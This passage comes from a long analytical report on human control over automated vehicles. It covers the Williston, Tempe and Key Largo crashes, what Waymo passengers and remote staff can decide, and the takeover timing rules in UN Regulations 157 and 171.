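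The first explanation agrees with the official report, but the second needs correcting. Autopilot measured the turning force on the steering wheel, and if it detected no hands for long enough, it went through a fixed sequence:

1. a message telling the driver to hold the wheel
2. a chime
3. a louder chime
4. a final message
5. a full stop in the current lane, with the hazard lights on.

On this trip the message appeared seven times and the first chime sounded six times, but the second chime never sounded, so the driver must have responded each time, either to the message or to the first chime. His last action came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. That is long enough to cover 3.7 kilometres at that speed, but it hardly suggests that he had abandoned the controls altogether.

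The car had a strategy for an unresponsive driver, although it would have stopped in the traffic lane rather than the emergency lane. The strategy failed because the car could measure his responsiveness only by detecting his hands on the wheel, and it counted each brief touch as evidence that he was supervising. It detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1 percent of the time on Autopilot, and once went nearly six minutes between alerts without detecting them. The NTSB objected that driving is a visual task and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

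This correction makes the control gap harder to close. If the driver had ignored the alarms, a stricter alarm might have been enough, but when a driver responds to alarms and then looks away again, the car has to detect whether he is watching the road. The NTSB therefore asked manufacturers to find better ways to sense a driver's engagement.

Tesla changed the alerts four months after the crash. At this speed and with no vehicle ahead, the first message now came after two minutes without hands on the wheel. If those two minutes had started at the driver's last action, the message would have appeared about eight seconds after the collision. But Tesla also began disabling automatic steering after three warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Under that rule, this driver would probably have lost automatic steering well before Williston if he had behaved the same way.

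The car also let the driver's choices override two more distal reasons. The owner's manual said automatic steering was only for "highways and limited-access roads", but the software let him use it on a road with junctions and driveways. It also let him set the speed to 74 mph, and would have allowed up to 90 on that road. NTSB member Christopher Hart wrote in a concurring statement that few owners read the manual and that this road was arguably a highway anyway. The NTSB asked manufacturers to stop such systems from working outside the conditions they were designed for.

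### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds

On 18 March 2018, an Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automation, had detected her well before the collision. The automation was supposed to do all the driving on a mapped route, but the operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency.

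The table follows the second-by-second record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software calculated | What the vehicle or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the Volvo's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | Continues |
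| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Continues |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, stationary | Continues |
| 2.5 | A bicycle moving along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the Volvo's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the Volvo's path | Can no longer steer round it; suppresses braking for one second |
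| 1 | No change | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | A collision is still likely | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors kept detecting the pedestrian, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her. Each time, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she had been walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

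Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. Whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not signal to the operator that this second had begun. If the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits when the second ended, it would sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

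We can estimate what that second cost. Tempe police found that the Volvo could slow down at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Its stopping distance was

19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres.

In theory, braking as hard as possible at that moment would have narrowly avoided her. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. With braking limited to the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop.

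### What the operator could have done

The vehicle was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet displaying information about the automation, but the tablet recorded no interaction around that time. Her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

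She had a clear view of the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds. If she had been watching and had needed 2.7 seconds to take over, roughly the average in the experiments, she would have had more than 50 metres left to brake, over twice the distance required. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the pedestrian or lessened the impact. It was too late to avoid the collision by the time she looked up, and certainly by the time the alert sounded.

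The operator was on her second lap of a test loop that she had completed 73 times before, so she had no destination that the vehicle could have helped her reach better. The important reason was the pedestrian's safety, which the law required drivers to protect, and the operator presumably had no wish to hurt anyone. The software instead reflected its designers' wish to avoid unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. That wish was reasonable, but their solution depended on somebody else watching the road.

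Whenever its automation was on, Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, because the two companies considered the systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

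The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage.

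Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminally charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. This outcome may be legally correct, since she was watching television when her job was to watch the road. But it fits poorly with the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Uber's engineers knew that the software would delay its response by one second, but only the operator could have acted during that second, and no alert marked its start.

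### Key Largo: a foot on the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both were standing beside the SUV. Raw Story's *Tesla suffers major court loss as judge upholds $243 million penalty* adds that the car had passed a stop sign and a flashing red light.

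McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. At 62 mph, the car covered 28 metres per second and needed about 48 metres to stop under hard braking. To stop at the intersection, McGee or the car had to start braking at least 1.7 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached it. The two people beside the SUV depended entirely on him and the car to do this, and McGee could have done it if he had been looking at the road.

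The car responded to the most proximal reason it could detect, the pressure of McGee's foot on the accelerator. It did not respond to his wish not to hit anybody or to the public authority's reason for putting up the stop sign. The pressure on the pedal also may not have shown much about what McGee wanted. A driver who presses the accelerator while watching the road has probably decided to go faster, but a driver searching the floor may not have decided anything about the intersection ahead.

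In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent responsible. The judgment against Tesla was $243 million. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and the rest was Tesla's share of the compensation.

The victims' lawyer argued that Autopilot, and Tesla's misrepresentation of what it could do, had played an integral part in the crash. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been speeding with his eyes off the road. It concentrated on the last few seconds, when his foot on the accelerator had overridden the system. The plaintiffs' case also depended on the time before that, when Tesla's claims could have led him to believe he could safely look away. The jury could accept both accounts, and its division of fault suggests that it did.

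According to Electrek, Tesla argued that the verdict was contrary to Florida law, due process and common sense, and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla also claims that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap is three times Tesla's roughly $43 million share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $172 million.

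Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the case as pending, filed a brief with other business groups in July 2026. They argue that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla that day, arguing, according to its summary, that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to warrant punishment. The court could therefore reduce the punitive damages without clearing Tesla of responsibility for the crash.

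### The case for the makers

Tesla can point out that the drivers at Williston and Key Largo had accepted the job of supervising. In the car's manual, Tesla told the Williston driver to keep his hands on the wheel at all times, and he received seven reminders from the car in 41 minutes. It seems odd to let adults drive but say that they can't take responsibility for watching a road. Manufacturers also have good reason to let the accelerator override the automation, which the carmakers' principles presented by Tellis require at Level 2. A driver may need to accelerate out of the way of a lorry, or to override phantom braking like that reported by Suryana's Tesla drivers.

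Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable too. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking, but frequent hard braking for no reason would presumably cause more of them. Stopping in a lane of a fast road because the driver has not touched the wheel is also dangerous.

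These arguments are strong against a car that takes control from a driver who is watching the road, but much weaker against the changes the NTSB asked for after Williston. A system that cannot be switched on outside its design conditions, or that checks whether the driver is looking ahead, still leaves the driver in control of the pedals. When its camera shows the driver bent over, a car could also give less weight to pressure on the accelerator, or at least sound an alarm before a stop sign. This would carry some risk of error, but less than disabling the pedal.

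A driver can sincerely agree to supervise the automation and still be unable to stay vigilant for 37 minutes. His agreement doesn't make the arrangement safe, though it may justify holding him partly responsible, as the Key Largo jury did with McGee.

### What regulators have examined since

NHTSA has become less willing to treat misuse of supervised systems as the driver's responsibility alone. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's driver alerts after the agency concluded that the system's controls might not prevent misuse. NHTSA also opened an investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, after fatal crashes into stationary vehicles at night, and upgraded it in January 2025.

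In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after reports that cars had run red lights or driven against traffic. Unlike at Williston, where the system failed to respond to a hazard, here the system may create one that the driver must then correct. The agency is therefore also examining how much warning and time drivers get. Opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect, and the reports that prompt one may be incomplete or mistaken.

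### The crashes that did not happen

Investigators study crashes, so they have no comparable records of drivers who looked away for five seconds while Autopilot braked for the car ahead, or of operators who saw a pedestrian in time and stopped. The three crashes therefore don't show whether supervised automation causes more crashes than it prevents. After the Williston crash, the NTSB concluded that nobody could determine the safety effects of these systems without reliable figures on which ones were in use and how many miles people drove with them.

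Even when some of the figures exist, a single crash is too little data to calculate a reliable rate. Uber's vehicles had completed the 11.2-mile loop in Tempe about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is a far higher rate than the average for ordinary driving, but if the pedestrian had crossed ten seconds later, the same vehicles with the same faults would have had no deaths on that route.

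In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with their systems on. Since 2021, NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but not of miles driven. Even with mileage data, a fair comparison would have to account for people using these systems mostly on motorways, where driving is already safer.

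## Driverless taxis in service: what a passenger can still decide

Unlike the drivers at Williston and Key Largo and the operator in Tempe, a passenger in a driverless taxi can't brake, even if there is a pedal in front of the empty driver's seat. Waymo forbids riders to sit in that seat or touch the steering wheel, pedals or other driving controls, and may permanently ban those who do (*Announcements*). Riders have to make requests through a screen, an app or a call to the company. Waymo, the leading provider of such taxis according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), publishes a fairly full account of what riders may ask for.

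### What a passenger can ask for

Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* tells riders that they can change their destination, have the car pull over or cancel the trip in the app. Waymo's *In-car features* also describes a pull-over option on the car's screen and a button for calling support. The table lists these requests and a few others.

| Request | When the car acts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Change the destination | During the trip; no stated time | The price may change, and the car may stop a short walk away |
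| Add a stop | During the trip; no stated time | Four stops at most, for a small fee each; no drive-throughs |
| Pull over | When the car finds a safe place | The ride ends there unless the rider cancels the request |
| Pull ahead | On arrival, if the drop-off spot is unsuitable | The car chooses another spot nearby |
| Call support | At any time | The rider speaks to an employee, not to the car |

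The software decides where and when to carry out these requests, though Waymo doesn't describe the car as refusing any of them. The wait is longest on a freeway, because the cars are designed to exit and stop on a nearby road, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). If a passenger asks to stop when the car is travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) and the next exit is two miles ahead, she waits almost two minutes just to reach the exit.

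This is sensible if she feels sick, but much less so if the cabin is filling with smoke. The car cannot distinguish these cases because the button sends only her request, without the reason. She could explain it to a support employee, but that takes time too.

Being able to talk to the car has not given passengers much more control over how it drives. In August 2026, Google announced that Waymo had put its Gemini assistant into a new vehicle, the Ojai. Passengers can tell it to change the temperature or ask about a monument they are passing. They can also ask it to have the car pull over, but Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) explains that Gemini otherwise controls neither the car's movement nor its route, and has no access to real-time driving data. If the woman on her way home said "please drop back from that lorry", the assistant would probably understand her but could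 not make the car do it.

Waymo has good reasons to keep the assistant apart from the driving software, since passengers may be joking or drunk, or may want to break the speed limit. But these are stronger reasons against obeying every command than against accepting a few preferences within safe limits, such as a longer gap to the car ahead or gentler cornering. *CARE-Drive* shows, though only in tests, that giving a model human reasons in words can change its driving decisions.

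The passenger has limited influence on the route as well. Waymo's *Freeway routes* advises riders to preview the route before they order a car, and warns that the car may leave the freeway during the trip. The software may also change the route to avoid a busy junction or because the car has missed a turn. Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route, so such a detour makes the trip longer without raising the fare. The woman who prefers the road along the river could perhaps get it by adding a stop there and paying the extra fee.

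Riders can also comment on a trip afterwards, and Waymo's *Feedback* says that a team regularly reviews their comments. A complaint about harsh braking may therefore influence how the cars drive some months later, but it cannot affect the ride it was about.

### A blocked car, a followed car and a closed area

Tracking concerns what the car would have done if the passenger's reasons had been different. Most rides provide little evidence about this, because the passenger wants to go to one place and the car takes her there. Rides on which her reasons change provide more.

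In 2024, a passenger known as Amina V. was riding through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi when it stopped at a red light. A man stood in front of it and asked for her phone number. The Autopian quotes her as saying that the car then would not move and that its screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 854* records that two men had blocked the car, that she felt trapped and that Waymo's support staff intervened.

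San Francisco Download's *What Happens When Your Waymo Gets Attacked?* (2026) describes a longer case from January 2026, in which a man punched the windows of a car carrying Doug Fulop and two companions and screamed at them for giving money to a robot. Support told them to stay where they were. Nobody took remote control or drove out to help. After six minutes the attacker became distracted and stepped back, the sensors registered a clear path, and the car drove away. The source is a small website, but the car's behaviour fits the earlier case and Waymo's warning that a car may remain stationary until the police arrive.

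None of the requests in the table would have helped these passengers much. Pulling over is pointless when the car has already stopped, and a new destination doesn't move a blocked car. A human driver might have sounded the horn, reversed or edged round the man, but might also have panicked and run him over. The passengers presumably didn't want him hurt, so the car responded to one of their reasons by staying still, but it had no way to respond to their wish to get away.

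In another case, a passenger named Stephanie was riding home with her sister when men in another car began to follow them. The Auto Wire reports that she panicked and could not work out how to change the destination to avoid leading the men to her home. The sisters arrived safely, though terrified. Slashdot's *Some Passengers Riding in Waymo's Driverless Cars Face Uncomfortable Situations* reports that Waymo later declined to give her the car's video, which might have shown the other car's number plate.

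The car was still following her plan to go home after she had changed her mind. She was allowed to revise the plan and needed only a quick way to do so. In a later version of the app, according to Waymo, a rider changes the drop-off point by opening a tab called "My trip", swiping up, tapping "Edit trip" and choosing a new spot. These steps, easy on an ordinary evening, are hard with a car full of strangers behind. The Auto Wire suggests a single emergency button that reroutes the car. Such a button would give the passenger no control over steering or braking, and Waymo could choose suitable destinations in advance, such as a police station open all night.

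The third kind of conflict is between the passenger and the company. *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls*, a 2026 news story, reports that a car stopped taking its passenger, Schwartz, towards the destination. A Waymo employee suggested requesting another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". A spokesperson said the operations team had restricted the car after learning of a planned protest. Waymo refunded Schwartz and promised to look into how it could have served the rider better.

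The restriction may have been a sensible precaution, and Schwartz might have agreed with it, but a human taxi driver could have mentioned the protest and offered to stop a few streets away. The company's reason was no more general than Schwartz's plan to reach a destination. It took priority because the company controls the fleet.

All these rides became news because they went badly. Waymo's spokesman told the Anchorage Daily News (2024) that harassment and attempts to enter its cars during a ride were "extremely rare". By February 2026, the company was providing over 400,000 rides a week, so even rare events could produce regular news stories. These rides show how the cars and staff respond when a passenger's aim changes or is blocked, but not how often this happens.

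### What the remote staff do

A passenger who calls for help may imagine someone in a control room taking the wheel. At Waymo, that is not what usually happens. The company divides the work among several teams:

- **Rider support** talks to passengers.
- **Remote assistance** answers questions from the car's software.
- **The Event Response Team**, part of remote assistance, deals with crashes and safety incidents.
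- **Roadside assistance** goes to the car and can drive it by hand.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that when the software needs information about a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistance employee, who looks at the scene and offers advice. The software may use or reject that advice. In February 2026, around 70 of these employees were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. This is feasible only because they do not watch any car continuously. Only the Event Response Team, which works in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

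*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on answers from seven companies that operate automated vehicles about their remote staff. Tesla's employees can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), while the other companies generally limit their staff to advice. None of the seven would disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the driving depends on that help.

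The companies were more willing to give figures for latency, the delay in sending information between the vehicle and the remote employee. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's latency is usually between 100 and 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

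These figures measure how long a signal takes to travel. They can make help seem faster than it is because they leave out the time an employee needs to notice the request, understand the scene and reply. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed seconds to do something similar while sitting in the car. The senator had asked for the time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, but Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company argues instead that safety should not depend on a reply, because a truck that receives none would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

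The companies also assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but in one case the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote employee had given the car incorrect information. Such failures can be expected because the software requests advice in situations it cannot confidently handle, which are often those where it is least able to recognise a bad answer.

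For passengers, the more important limitation is that the software, not the rider, starts a remote assistance session. If a man stands in the road and threatens the woman inside, the car may register an obstacle and correctly wait. She can tell rider support, which can pass the problem on, but helping passengers is not the main job of the employees who advise the car. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Gazetteer that Waymo has maintained that its remote operators do not deal with riders' personal safety. He was also not sure that letting call-centre staff drive cars away from danger would be the right solution. A remote driver would see the scene through cameras and after a delay, while an attacker might be only a metre from the wheels.

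If the car cannot continue, Waymo promises that roadside assistance will arrive within a few minutes and drive the passenger to her destination. That is good service for a flat tyre, but the attack on Fulop lasted only six minutes, so help on that timescale could arrive after such an attack had ended.

### How people can keep control without driving

Passengers can decide little and remote staff mostly advise, but Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) argue in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* that this does not mean no one has much control over these cars. They focus on city streets, where automated cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who often misjudge what the others will do.

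Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have discussed three ways to help automated cars and people share the road. Designers could make the cars drive more like people, which would include bending some traffic rules, but manufacturers would then decide which laws matter. Society could instead make people behave more like machines, with speed limiters in cars or even devices that buzz to warn pedestrians, but this would restrict people's freedom and privacy. Or cars could hand difficult situations back to a driver, which would bring back all the problems of takeovers.

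Mecacci and colleagues interpret these costs as failures of control, in which people lose control or the wrong people gain it. Their alternative depends on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People have meaningful control over a system if it responds to their reasons and they understand it and their responsibility for it.
2. They can meet both conditions without operating the system at the time. An engineer may have done so years earlier, and a lawmaker may never have seen the car.
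3. Removing the driver's operational role therefore need not remove human control.

The argument is valid, and the second step is plausible. A driverless taxi stops for a pedestrian because legislators and engineers wanted it to. But the conclusion is only that *some* people can remain in control, which leaves open whether the passenger is one of them.

One proposal for deciding whose reasons a car should respond to ranks people in four levels. Pedestrians and cyclists are at the bottom, followed by drivers and passengers, then designers, and finally road authorities. The car should respond to the lowest level whose reasons fit those of the levels above it, but a higher level counts only if it complies with the levels above it. Suppose a manufacturer programmed its taxis to exceed the speed limit, and a passenger wanted hers to obey it. Her wish conflicts with the design, but the design conflicts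 with the law, so the car should follow her wish. Requiring higher levels to comply fixes a problem in the 2019 procedure, which allowed an excluded reason to exclude others.

Pedestrians are at the bottom of the pyramid because they are vulnerable and never chose to have automated cars on their streets. Mecacci and colleagues openly call this a normative decision that does not follow from the proximity of the pedestrians' reasons. That is better than assigning priority by proximity alone.

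At a zebra crossing, the car stops for a pedestrian who crosses lawfully. If the passenger wants to drive on, she can no longer control the car. But if a pedestrian steps out to hold up traffic, the people in the vehicle get priority. They may sound the horn, take over and steer carefully round the pedestrian, or leave the response to the software, but the car must still not injure the pedestrian.

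The men who blocked Amina's car closely match the pedestrians in this last example. Under the rule, the car should have protected them from harm but stopped complying with their wish to detain her. Instead it stayed, as they wanted, and she had none of the choices that the rule would give her. Waymo's service therefore provides the protection for pedestrians that Mecacci and colleagues want, but not the transfer of control to the passenger.

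It would be unwise to transfer all of a driver's control to passengers. In some cities Waymo carries unaccompanied riders as young as 13, and many adults take taxis because they have been drinking. Mecacci and colleagues want designers to ensure that a system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. That supports keeping passengers away from the steering wheel, though a horn button would require little training. Taken literally, the requirement goes too far, since a six-year-old at a crossing has no idea how an automated car works, and the car must still respond to her. It makes sense only for people who are to direct the car.

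### Trains, taxis and the passenger's share

A critic can still object that a passenger who can choose a destination and ask to stop has hardly any control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio raised much the same objection in 2019 to the view that following a driver's general plan is enough for control. The later paper replies in part that users could select a driving style, and that the system treats everyone as in control as long as their reasons fit those of the levels above.

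The second part of the reply is weak. If a passenger loses control as soon as she disagrees, she may never have had much control. A woman whose train goes where she wants does not control it, since it would have gone there anyway. A taxi passenger does control the destination, because the taxi would have gone elsewhere if she had asked, but she does not control its distance from the lorry ahead, even if she finds that distance comfortable.

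But passengers who have little control don't necessarily have cause to complain. Train passengers cannot change the route or ask the driver to slow down, and they can get off only at a station. Few of them mind, and nobody blames them if the train hits a car at a level crossing. This arrangement is fair by the standard that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, under which responsibility should not exceed authority. A driverless taxi can be fair to its passenger in the same way, as long as the company doesn't hold her responsible for manoeuvres she could not influence.

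Unlike a rider in a driverless taxi, a passenger in a traditional taxi can talk to the driver. She doesn't steer either, but she can tell him that she feels sick, that someone is following them or that she would rather stay behind the lorry, and he can consider her reason as well as her request. Blacklane, a chauffeur service, does not let customers change the destination of a booking, but it advises those already on the road to ask the chauffeur, who will see whether he can accommodate them. Waymo's riders formally have more control over their destination than Blacklane's, but a chauffeur can respond to many things that no one thought to include as options on a screen.

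A driver can also ignore his passenger, or be the reason she feels unsafe. Several of the women in the reports of harassment had chosen driverless taxis because drivers had made them uncomfortable. Having no driver serves an aim that lasts the whole trip, and they may reasonably value that more than influence over a lane change. After her experience, Stephanie said she would still feel safe in a driverless car during the day, but that at night she might be safer with someone else in the car.

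## Laws and technical rules: how long a person is given and who answers

Laws set the duties of a person in an automated vehicle and divide control between the person and the vehicle, sometimes to the second. The most detailed rules are United Nations regulations made under a 1958 agreement. A manufacturer has to show that a type of vehicle meets them before an authority approves it, and countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals. These regulations bind manufacturers rather than drivers, so national law determines who pays for a crash and who is punished for it.

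### Ten seconds on standby

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, which corresponds to SAE Level 3. The system may work only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, dated January 2021 in the United Nations treaty record, limited the speed to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

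The person at the wheel may stop watching the road, as far as national law permits, but she must remain available. When the system needs her, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand:

1. At the start, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. If she has been watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes more intense and includes a vibration or similar physical signal.
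3. After ten seconds at the earliest, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if she has not responded.

During the ten seconds the car has to keep driving. In the manoeuvre that follows, it switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), it covers 361 metres in the ten seconds and then needs at least

36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

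and another nine seconds to stop. The woman on her way home can still take over during those nine seconds, so she has about 19 seconds before the car is stationary. The system then switches off, and she cannot use it again until she has restarted the car.

For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or heavy rain, the request must come as soon as the system detects it.

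The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second. It must also treat her as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. If she falls asleep, the car may take 30 seconds to detect it, warn her for 15 seconds and then wait ten seconds after the takeover request. The system could therefore drive for 55 seconds while she sleeps, possibly at 130 km/h, before it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre.

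### When the car does not wait

The ten-second period has two exceptions. After a severe failure of the vehicle or its automation, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent it, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving where appropriate.

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a pallet 200 metres ahead. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 130 metres to stop. It can brake fairly gently if it starts at once, but if it is still at full speed 130 metres from the pallet, it must treat the situation as an emergency. Regulation 157 requires the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. In this case, the law already requires what the experiments suggested, that a car should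 brake without waiting for its driver when she has too little time.

The regulation also lets the car reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's steering, braking or acceleration if it detects that her input is about to cause a collision. This is close to what Lucy's car did in the fog, except that Lucy was driving by hand and the regulation applies only while the automation is on. The regulation contains nothing that would make a driver stop and help, as John's car did.

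The force needed to override the automatic steering must vary with signs of the driver's attention, such as whether she is looking at the road or the mirrors. A car can therefore respond less readily when a driver pulls the wheel while looking at her phone, since she may not have decided where to go. Pressing the accelerator may override the system's speed control, but it also triggers a takeover request, and it must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. At Key Largo, by contrast, the driver's foot overrode Autopilot's speed control while he was looking for his phone.

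### The supervisor is given no time

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which it treats as Level 2. The driver must monitor the road permanently and is responsible throughout, so she may never leave a hazard to the car, even briefly. The regulation's many time limits, given in seconds, set how soon the car must respond when she is inattentive.

Above 10 km/h, if she looks away from the road, the latest times are as follows:

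| Seconds after she looks away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ask her to look at the road |
| 8 | Intensify the request, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 | Tell her to take unassisted control immediately |
| 18 | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop |

If a driver's hands are off the wheel but her eyes are on the road, the first request may come after ten seconds and the stop may begin after 30. A manufacturer can choose shorter times. If she repeatedly fails to respond, the system must become unavailable for the rest of the drive.

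Suppose the woman is supervising such a system at 130 km/h and looks down just as the pallet comes into view 200 metres ahead. She travels 181 metres in five seconds, so the first request to look up may come when she is 19 metres away. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and if it detects the risk, it "shall aim to" avoid the collision or make it less severe. UNECE says it uses these words for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. Much of the difference between supervising and standing by is in this wording, since the standby driver's system "shall be able to" stop for a blocked lane.

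Regulation 171 corrects the main weakness of the Autopilot version involved at Williston, because a touch on the wheel no longer counts as proof that the driver is watching. But a driver who has looked away may count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away, but leaves the details to them. UNECE also concedes that the monitoring cannot directly detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

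The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules in the manoeuvres it starts. Because the driver is responsible for the manoeuvres she starts, the system only assists with those and does not ensure that they are legal. A supervising driver's proximal wish can therefore prevail over the more distal traffic law, which is the opposite of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's first rule.

The boundary between supervising and standing by is also moving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a later series of amendments provides for manoeuvres that the system starts and for systems that omit the request to put hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also records that when a UN working party adopted a draft of the next series in 2026, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that these extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The warning seems justified,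 because UNECE writes in the introduction to Regulation 171 that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better, and a driver whose car changes lanes while her hands are in her lap may reasonably be unsure of her role.

### Rules for vehicles without a driver

Neither regulation fits a driverless taxi. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems in general, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a regulation under the 1958 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses and lorries.

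The regulation is not yet in force, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted identical rules under a second agreement because the United States, Canada and China do not belong to the first. Countries in the second agreement have to put the rules into effect through their own legislation or rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). American passengers may therefore wait longer for any benefit.

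Manufacturers will have four main duties, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must:

- run a safety management system, which is an organised process for finding and controlling risks
- present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task safely
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- monitor it in service and report what happens.

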